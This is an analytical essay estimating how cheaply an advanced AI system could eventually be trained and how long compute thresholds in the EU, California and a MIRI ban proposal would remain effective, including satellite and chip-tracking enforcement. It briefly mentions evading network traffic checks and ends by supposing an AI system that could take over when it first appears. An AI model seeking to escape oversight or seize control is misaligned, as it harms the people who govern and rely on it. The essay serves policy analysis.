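Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proved something closer to a lower bound for AI. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, considered programs that read an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and guess each next digit. Such a predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg gave it unlimited time, memory and data. He showed that any predictor p that can learn every sequence with a complexity up to n must be about that complex itself:

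K(p) ≥ n − c.

K(p) is the predictor's own complexity, and c is a constant that depends on the programming language. The proof is short:

1. Take any predictor, and write a program that runs it and outputs the opposite of each guess. The predictor gets every digit of the resulting sequence wrong.
2. This program is just the predictor plus a few instructions, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor.
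3. If the predictor can learn every sequence with a complexity up to n, this sequence must have a complexity above n. The predictor must then be nearly that complex too.

The bound is almost exact, because Legg also describes a predictor only slightly longer than n bits that can learn all these sequences.

Turning this into a number for AI would require knowing n for a skilled person, but people don't meet the theorem's condition for any large n. A fairly short encryption program can produce a sequence that no scientist could predict, so human-level work doesn't require the ability to learn every sequence up to that complexity.

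Legg also showed that the bound nearly disappears for sequences that a computer could produce in practice. If a program can write the first n digits of a sequence in fewer than 2^n steps, for all large n, then one short, fixed predictor can learn it. After seeing n digits, this predictor runs every program up to n bits long for 2^(n+1) steps each, and uses one whose output matches those digits to predict the next. Only sequences that take even longer to compute require a complex predictor.

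But after 100 digits, the short predictor could need about 6 × 10^60 steps to make its next guess, far more than the 10^41 FLOP that Cotra estimated for all of evolution. A program can be short if it has unlimited time, so a bound on length doesn't give a bound on compute. Legg notes that his theorem extends to measures of complexity that include running time, but this version doesn't give a FLOP figure for a real task either.

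He also proved that beyond some level of complexity, nobody can prove that a particular predictor has this general ability, even when it does. For reasonable choices of mathematical system, he puts that level at around 1,000 bits. Researchers would then have to build very general predictors mainly by experiment.

The space needed to store facts sets a more practical minimum, but for memory rather than compute, and a system can avoid it by looking facts up instead of storing them.

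### Guessing how much room is left

Without a proof, the best available figures are guesses. In its research note on physical limits, Forethought estimates that better software could add about 12 orders of magnitude of effective compute, with a range of 9 to 15. Five of these come from closing the gap between an assumed training run of 10^29 FLOP and the 10^24 FLOP of a human lifetime. Another 4 to 10 come from learning more efficiently than people do.

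The figure of 4 to 10 comes from Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden. They start from an AI that could fully automate AI research and suppose that training it takes 10^28 FLOP. They put it 2 to 6 orders of magnitude behind human learning, so their total is 6 to 16. They list seven ways to improve on human learning:

| Possible gain | Guessed factor | Basis |
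|---|---|---|
| More training data for the size of the network | 10 to 100,000 | A formula for language models, applied to the brain |
| Learning only what is relevant | 3 to 10 | People study for at most 8 hours a day, and partly other subjects |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 | How much more people learn from outstanding teachers |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 | Guess |
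| Combining what makes some people cleverer than others | 3 to 10 | Rough calculation from IQ scores |
| A better learning method than evolution found | 3 to 30 | Guess |
| Copies that share their thoughts directly | 3 to 10 | Guess |

The calculation from IQ scores assumes that doubling the computation in a lifetime of learning is equivalent to a gain of about 30 IQ points. A gain of 100 points would then be equivalent to multiplying the computation by about ten.

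Multiplying the low figures gives about 7,000, or 4 orders of magnitude, and multiplying the high ones gives about 90 trillion, or 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden thought 14 was extremely high and that some of the gains might overlap, so they lowered the top of the range to 10. They also note that the total would be much larger than any gain in training efficiency so far.

In a LessWrong discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, one of the authors said he got the numbers by interviewing people about how AI might improve on the brain, asking how large they guessed each gain would be, and having others review the results. He added the item about a better learning method after a reviewer pointed out it was missing.

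One critic wrote that the paper offered no evidence about where the limits are. The author disagreed, because readers can see the reasoning behind some of the figures, and because the interviews turned up several large improvements when they might have turned up none. He accepted that the true uncertainty is much wider than the paper's range, a point Lukas Finnveden had also made. A wider range would allow for a minimum that is much lower or much higher.

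The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts the same period differently. According to Davidson and Houlden, the project's Kokotajlo and Lifland put more weight on how long human researchers would take to build superhuman AI without help from AI. This approach in effect assumes that companies will have enough compute for superhuman AI, so the forecast depends less on the minimum compute needed. Even if the forecast is right about when such systems arrive, it doesn't show how little compute they could eventually need.

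### The largest gain on the list

The possible gain from more training data accounts for up to five of the orders of magnitude. DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that a language model should train on about 20 tokens for every parameter. Davidson and Houlden treat each of the brain's roughly 10^14 synapses as a parameter and each second of life as one piece of data. Thirty years is only about 10^9 seconds, so by this standard the brain has far too little data for its size. Tamay Besiroglu calculated for them that a model with a better balance of parameters and data could match the brain with 4.5 orders of magnitude less training compute.

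That would be 3 × 10^19 FLOP. At 20 tokens per parameter, the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token gives

6 × N × 20N = 3 × 10^19, so N ≈ 500 million parameters.

The model would be a third the size of GPT-2, trained on about 10 billion tokens. Developers have trained many models like this, and none comes close to matching a person. The formula must therefore greatly underestimate what a brain learns from its data, perhaps because a second of experience contains much more than one token, or because the brain learns differently. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the formula might not apply to the brain. An organism that could study for thousands of years would probably still learn more, but we can't tell from this calculation how much compute that would save.

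### More ability or less compute?

One tempting calculation reduces the compute of a human lifetime by these gains. If people need 10^24 FLOP to learn what they know, and better methods could save 4 to 10 orders of magnitude, a machine might need only 10^14 to 10^20 FLOP. The result doesn't depend on the size of the assumed training run, because the calculation starts from the brain's compute.

Davidson and Houlden's figures describe how much more capable a system could become with the same training compute, not how far compute could be cut at a fixed level of ability. They write in a footnote that the room for such cuts could be much smaller, because they eventually run into very hard limits. For example, nobody could train a human-level AI with the compute that GPT-4 uses for a single token.

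The two quantities are equal only if a method helps by the same factor at every scale. The transformer helped large training runs far more than small ones. Gains that depend on 10^28 FLOP could likewise shrink or disappear in a small run.

Some of the gains also don't belong in an estimate of the minimum for human-level ability. Copies that share their thoughts would make a better team, but they wouldn't reduce the compute needed to train one skilled worker. Learning only what is relevant could help an automated AI researcher, but not a system that has to match people across all cognitive work. Davidson and Houlden's better learning method could, in the extreme, include knowledge that AI systems write directly into the program, which would save training compute partly by moving the work into discovery.

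Leaving out teamwork, relevance and the doubtful gain from more data reduces the combined factor to between about 80 and 9,000,000. A machine would then need 10^17 to 10^22 FLOP, still assuming the remaining guesses are right, can be multiplied together, and hold at small scale. Uncertainty about the brain's speed could move the range by another two orders of magnitude in either direction.

The wider range, 10^14 to 10^20 FLOP, runs from the implausible to the merely unproven:

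| Training compute | Equivalent at 10^15 FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central figure for the brain | Largest ordinary network that could read a college student's 350 million words once |
|---|---|---|
| 10^14 FLOP | a tenth of a second | 48,000 parameters |
| 10^17 FLOP | 100 seconds | 48 million parameters |
| 10^20 FLOP | 28 hours | 48 billion parameters |

With 10^20 FLOP, a network about large enough to store Byrnes's first estimate of an adult's knowledge, at 2 bits per parameter, could be trained in the ordinary way on all these words once. No known method would turn this into human-level ability.

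At 10^14 FLOP, the network could use only about 48,000 parameters for each word. This doesn't prove that the low end is impossible, because the network could have many more parameters in total and use a different small subset for each word. But Llama 3.1-405B uses the same amount of compute to write about 120 tokens. A method that taught a machine to do a scientist's job with so little compute would have to be unlike anything researchers have found, and Davidson and Houlden's list gives no good reason to expect one.

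### How much better can chips get?

Physics sets limits on how much computation a chip can do with a given amount of energy. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated this limit for CMOS chips, the kind in nearly all computers. They started with 4-bit arithmetic, which uses the least energy, and divided the energy of each operation into two main parts:

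energy per FLOP = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (energy per wire × number of wires).

A transistor that switched at Landauer's limit would be too unreliable, so one estimate assumes that each switch uses 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 joules. A simple 4-bit multiplier needs about 300 transistors, and around a tenth of them switch in a typical operation. The estimate therefore uses a minimum of 30 switches per FLOP, and allows up to 3,000 to include the circuits that control the arithmetic.

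The energy needed to charge a wire depends on its length, its surroundings and the square of the voltage. Today's chips run at about 0.7 volts, and Ho and colleagues considered 0.1 to 0.6 volts. Below about 0.1 volts, a transistor's "on" and "off" states become so similar that correcting the resulting errors would probably use up the energy saved by lowering the voltage. Ho and colleagues also found that current leaking through idle transistors should matter little.

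Ho and colleagues drew values at random from all these ranges and got a central estimate of 4.7 × 10^15 FLOP per joule with 4-bit numbers. A multiplier for numbers four times as long needs about 16 times the circuitry, so they divided by 16 to get 2.9 × 10^14 for 16-bit numbers. An H100 achieves about 1.4 × 10^12, so the central estimate allows a 207-fold improvement. The estimate is uncertain by a factor of about five in either direction, so the possible improvement could easily be anywhere from 40-fold to 1,000-fold.

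Their calculation assumes very short wires, mostly inside the arithmetic circuits, because they wanted an optimistic limit. By their figures for modern chips, fetching one 16-bit number from separate memory uses about 500 times as much energy as doing one operation on it, and someone running a single copy at home can't share each fetch among many copies. Memory also limits speed. Asterisk magazine reported in 2023 that the peak speed of chips had risen 90,000-fold in 20 years, while the rate at which memory could supply data had risen only 30-fold.

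### Down to Landauer's limit

Other kinds of chip might be more energy-efficient than CMOS. At room temperature, Landauer's limit allows about 3 × 10^20 bit erasures per joule. Forethought assumes that an 8-bit operation erases about 10 bits, because two 8-bit numbers go in and one comes out, and the intermediate steps erase a few more bits. This gives a limit of 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule. Forethought estimates that today's chips achieve about 10^13, which leaves room for an improvement of around 6.5 orders of magnitude.

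The figure for today's chips is too high for the H100, which does about 2.8 × 10^12 8-bit operations per joule at peak speed. The H100's efficiency could improve by about seven orders of magnitude before reaching the physical limit, assuming ten erasures per operation. That assumption is optimistic, and Carlsmith's figure for circuits that multiply the way today's chips do would leave only about five orders of magnitude.

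| Efficiency | FLOP per joule | Power for 10^15 FLOP/s | Electricity for 10^24 FLOP at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (16-bit) | 1.4 × 10^12 | 700 watts | $20,000 |
| Estimated CMOS limit (16-bit) | 2.9 × 10^14 | 3.4 watts | $100 |
| Landauer's limit (8-bit, 10 erasures per FLOP) | 3 × 10^19 | 0.00003 watts | a tenth of a cent |

The table leaves out cooling, memory and the price of the chips. Reversible computers, which avoid erasing information, could in principle use less energy than the figure in the last row. Ho and colleagues left them out because chips would need a substantial redesign, and nobody knows whether reversible computers can be practical.

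For ordinary chips, though, the limit on efficiency also limits how cheap computing can become. Even if the chips were free, a dollar of electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour could power at most about 10^22 16-bit operations at the CMOS limit.

None of these improvements changes the number of operations a task requires, so a legal cap of 10^24 FLOP would still cover the same training runs even on a perfect chip. But the machine could be smaller, use less power and produce less heat, which would make it harder for inspectors to find.

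## When could the cost fall within ordinary reach?

Suppose that one day a company trains the first AI system that can do the work of AI researchers, and that the training takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Grok 4's training took about that much, although Grok 4 can't do such work. The wait until someone could train an equally capable system with far less hardware is

years = log(starting compute ÷ available compute) ÷ log(yearly fall).

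Eight H100s running for a year at 40 percent of peak speed supply about 10^23 FLOP, which is 1/5,000 of the starting amount. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, it will reach that level in about 7.8 years (log 5,000 ÷ log 3). One RTX 5090 gaming card supplies about 2.6 × 10^21 FLOP in a year at the same percentage of peak speed.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Where the rate comes from | Wait for eight H100s | Wait for one RTX 5090 |
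|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | Contest to train a small network | 18 years | 26 years |
| 3× | The 2024 study of language models | 8 years | 11 years |
| 10× | Ho's judgement for Epoch AI | 3.7 years | 5.3 years |
| 60× | Scher's weighted average | 2.1 years | 3.0 years |

The waits begin when the first such system exists, and nobody knows when that will be. They apply only to people who know the best methods of the day, so if a company kept its methods secret, everyone else would wait longer. The 60× row also depends on later developers being able to learn from the outputs of stronger models.

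The gaming card's figures may also look optimistic because the network it could train is small. A year on the card is enough to train a network with about 4.7 billion parameters, at 20 training tokens per parameter. A network that small would have to be far better than anything its size today to do AI research.

### Cheaper chips

The table assumes that chips stay the same, but they are also improving. Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of new AI chips rose about 49 percent a year between 2023 and 2025, after inflation, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent. It rose only about 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips.

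Epoch AI multiplies each chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works on, so a chip gets no credit for doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long. Without this adjustment, estimates of progress can be far too high. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) finds that a well-known estimate of NVIDIA's progress is nearly double its own because that estimate mixes number formats. The paper also considers it implausible that the formats could keep getting shorter.

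For someone with a single card, speed per chip matters more than speed per dollar. Rahman estimates in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* that speed per chip grows 36 percent a year for 16-bit numbers. This estimate covers machine learning chips in general, so gaming cards may improve at a different rate.

Better chips don't always make computing cheaper to rent. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported in spring 2026 that rental prices for H100s had risen 40 percent, as AI companies and their customers competed for chips. Sarı, in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, tracks the prices that providers advertise. Between October 2024 and November 2026, the median for a group of chips from 2020 to 2023, which includes the H100, rose from $1.35 to $1.60 an hour. The median for the newest chips rose from $2.12 to $5.45, while the oldest group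 got cheaper. (The listings change from month to month, so some of the movement may come from a different mix of chips.)

Renting eight chips for a year at $1.60 an hour each would cost about $112,000. Buying eight H100s at Epoch AI's 2025 price of $26,000 each would cost $208,000, not including the rest of the computer. A small company or a criminal group could afford either, but few households could.

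### If the compute needed stops falling

The waits also depend on how far the compute needed can fall. Suppose the minimum for this system is 10^24 FLOP. Neither eight H100s nor a gaming card could then ever train it in a year, however fast methods improved. Training it would take more chips, better chips or a longer run.

A minimum of 10^21 FLOP would not change either wait, because both budgets are larger than that. It would matter only to someone who wanted to finish quickly, because one RTX 5090 would need four and a half months to do that much computation.

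The next table adds faster chips, assuming that both the set of eight data-centre chips and the gaming card get 36 percent faster each year. This is Rahman's rate for single chips and the low end of Epoch AI's range for growth in performance per dollar.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Eight chips, no minimum | Eight chips, minimum of 10^24 FLOP | One gaming card, no minimum | One gaming card, minimum of 10^24 FLOP |
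|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | 11 years | 11 years | 16 years | 19 years |
| 3× | 6 years | 7.5 years | 9 years | 19 years |
| 10× | 3.3 years | 7.5 years | 4.7 years | 19 years |
| 60× | 1.9 years | 7.5 years | 2.8 years | 19 years |

If the minimum is 10^24 FLOP, it would take 19 years for a gaming card to be enough, at every rate in the table. Better methods would reduce the compute needed to that minimum sooner, and the rest of the wait is for a card about 380 times as fast as today's. Ordinary chips might just reach that speed. Such a card would draw about 270 watts at the limit of CMOS energy efficiency estimated by Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, so chip makers would have to get close to that limit within two decades.

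Nobody has shown that the minimum compute is as high as 10^24 FLOP. That figure matches the lifetime anchor's middle estimate, which is an upper bound on the minimum.

### Which assumptions matter most

The starting point has a fairly small effect on the wait unless the yearly fall is slow. Davidson and Houlden's figure for an automated AI researcher, 10^28 FLOP, is 20 times the starting point in these examples. Using it would add more than six years to each wait in the first table at a 1.6-fold yearly fall, about 2.7 years at threefold, and nine months at 60-fold.

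If there is no minimum compute requirement, the wait for eight H100s ranges from 2 to 18 years, depending on how fast methods improve. But the faster rates come mostly from large models and may not hold for small training runs. Suppose methods improve 10-fold a year until the system needs 10^24 FLOP (a threshold invented for illustration), and only 1.6-fold a year after that, as in the contest. With today's chips, the wait for eight H100s is then 7.6 years, compared with 3.7 if the 10-fold rate continued, and the wait for a gaming card is 15 years, compared with 5.3. Raising the first rate from 10-fold to 60-fold shortens each wait by only a little over a year, because most of the wait comes after the slowdown.

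If and when a home computer could train such a system depends mainly on whether efficiency gains keep working at small scale and on the minimum compute needed. Researchers know least about these two factors. The rate of efficiency gains for large models matters more to someone with hundreds or thousands of chips, who could train the system before either factor became a limit.

People with gaming cards might also pool them. Barnett's *The Closing Window* discusses distributed training, in which many small groups of chips work on one model over the internet. A thousand RTX 5090s could supply about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP in a year if linking them lost no efficiency, though in practice it would lose some. With a threefold yearly fall, the wait would be under 5 years instead of 11. Barnett suggests that governments could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or by asking internet providers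 to look for suspicious traffic, though skilled opponents might evade the traffic checks.

### How long would limits on compute last?

Governments began setting thresholds for training compute before anyone knew how much was dangerous. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, the first to take effect was in an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. President Trump revoked it in 2025.

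The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission can change this threshold or classify a model below it as a systemic risk. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Both laws impose duties such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents, but neither bans training above its threshold.

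Some researchers have proposed actual bans. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a team at MIRI suggests that the United States and China lead a coalition with these rules:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP.
- Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring.
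- Nobody may keep more than 16 H100s, or chips of equal power, outside monitored facilities.
- Research that would make AI more capable or the agreement harder to verify is restricted.

The next table shows how long the compute needed to train the system would take to fall from 5 × 10^26 FLOP to each threshold. After that time, someone could train the system without crossing that threshold.

| Threshold | 1.6× a year | 3× a year | 10× a year | 60× a year |
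|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, 10^26 FLOP | 3.4 years | 18 months | 8 months | 5 months |
| European Union, 10^25 FLOP | 8.3 years | 3.6 years | 1.7 years | 1 year |
| MIRI's ban, 10^24 FLOP | 13 years | 5.7 years | 2.7 years | 1.5 years |
| MIRI's monitoring, 10^22 FLOP | 23 years | 9.8 years | 4.7 years | 2.6 years |

Better chips don't affect these figures, because the rules count operations. A minimum on the compute needed could change them. If the system could never take less than 2 × 10^24 FLOP, for example, MIRI's ban would always cover it, but the thresholds in the two laws would still stop covering it on the dates shown.

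*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes two other proposals that would ban training only above 10^27 FLOP. A system that took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train would be below that threshold from the start, although both proposals also require a licence above 10^25 FLOP.

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* says nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system needs. The team therefore set its limit below the compute used to train many existing models, such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, even though it doesn't think those models are dangerous in the relevant sense. It expects that an agreement would take one or two years to come into force, and that methods would keep improving in the meantime. If the compute needed for a given capability fell 10-fold each year, then after two years 10^24 FLOP would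 achieve what takes 10^26 today.

The limit of 16 H100s is meant to make illegal training runs very slow. MIRI calculates that such a cluster would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP if each chip ran at half its peak speed for 8-bit numbers. At 40 percent of the peak for 16-bit numbers, the run would take about five years. MIRI thinks a run that long might be detected, but concedes that clusters this small probably can't be monitored reliably.

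### Why efficiency gains are hard to undo

Barnett describes two ways in which efficiency gains undermine a limit on training compute. First, a dangerous model may come to need less compute than the limit allows, so someone could train it legally in a monitored data centre. Governments can fix this by lowering the limit. Second, the same gains make it possible to train the model on small clusters that nobody monitors, and enforcing a lower limit then means finding and watching ever smaller groups of chips. A government that started with a limit of 10^24 FLOP and cut it to a third every year would have to police single gaming cards within five and a half years.

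Barnett rates continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. The paper doesn't argue separately for this rating, but once a method is published, thousands of people can copy it, and a government can't make them forget it. He rates losing track of existing chips as merely difficult to reverse, since chips are physical objects that inspectors can in principle find. He therefore wants governments to prepare before the compute needed falls too far, although he says nobody can tell in advance where the point of no return is.

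Limits on training also don't cover the compute used to run a model. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compares models trained with about 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP on GPQA Diamond, the set of hard science questions. To score 70 percent, the 10^24 models used about 1.6 million tokens, roughly 14 times as many as the 111,000 used by the 10^25 models. (The post gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be 25 times.) A smaller model uses less compute per token, so the gap in FLOP may be narrower.

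This lets people replace training compute with running compute, but only up to a point. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, scores stopped rising after a certain number of tokens, and models with more training did better at every token budget. On some of the hardest tests, a larger model also gained more from each extra token than a smaller one did. Longer reasoning could therefore weaken a 10^24 limit without making it useless.

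A finished model is a bigger problem. MIRI's proposal would let people keep using models from before the agreement, and train them further with up to 10^23 FLOP. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold the largest open-weight models. If one of these models turned out to be dangerous, or only a little more training away from it, the ban on new training runs would come too late. It would also come too late if someone stole the first dangerous system. Barnett thinks it very likely that such a model could run on an unmonitored cluster.

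### Large runs can disappear from view first

A limit on compute can fail well before ordinary people can afford enough of it, because inspectors have to find the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably spot data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough to run roughly 10,000 H100s. Below that, the smaller a site is, the harder it is to distinguish from other commercial buildings. This estimate comes from a single open study, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

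Ten thousand H100s running at 40 percent of peak speed could supply about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. If the compute needed to match a training run fell threefold each year, a run that first took 5 × 10^26 FLOP would fit within that yearly supply after 15 months. The chips would still cost about $260 million at Epoch AI's 2025 price, so those able to hide such a run would be governments and rich companies rather than hobbyists.

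Tracking chips from the factory depends less on the size of a site. Only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use, and only ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think that inspectors could follow each new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. This would miss chips already sold, and their analysis also excludes gaming cards, which would matter most if the compute needed fell that far.

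### Reasons to expect a longer wait

All four rates come from a period when companies were spending more on AI every year. If governments stopped the largest training runs and experiments, methods might improve more slowly. In the threshold table, slowing the fall from 10-fold to 1.6-fold a year would make MIRI's ban last 13 years instead of under 3.

But Barnett concludes from his catalogue of innovations that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, though they may have more effect as experiments grow. If past trends continue, the typical innovation in 2028 will need hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. The limits of compute caps are one reason MIRI's proposal also restricts research. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett notes that relatively few people can advance the leading models, which would make it harder for a government to recruit them in secret. Restrictions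 on people would do much less if AI systems could do the research themselves, as the dangerous system can in these examples.

Training might also need scarce data or expertise, which would make it visible even if it took little compute. Ordinary text isn't scarce. Good examples of reasoning are harder to get, but existing models can write them increasingly cheaply. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a standard set of tests has fallen by a median of 73-fold a year, or 27-fold using a different averaging method that excludes one outlier. Expertise is a stronger barrier to inventing a method than to using it. Matching GPT-2 once took a team at a leading laboratory, but now anyone can run Karpathy's published code.

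Defences could improve before dangerous AI came within ordinary reach. If the compute needed fell threefold a year and chips stayed as they are today, the owners of large computers would have nearly eight years before someone with eight H100s caught up with the first system. They could use that time, and the system itself, to repair software and prepare for new diseases. If the compute needed fell 60-fold a year, they would have two years, which may be enough to fix many flaws in a web browser but is very little time to build vaccine factories. A system that could have taken over when it first appeared might also be unable to defeat the defenders' newer AI by the time it was cheap.
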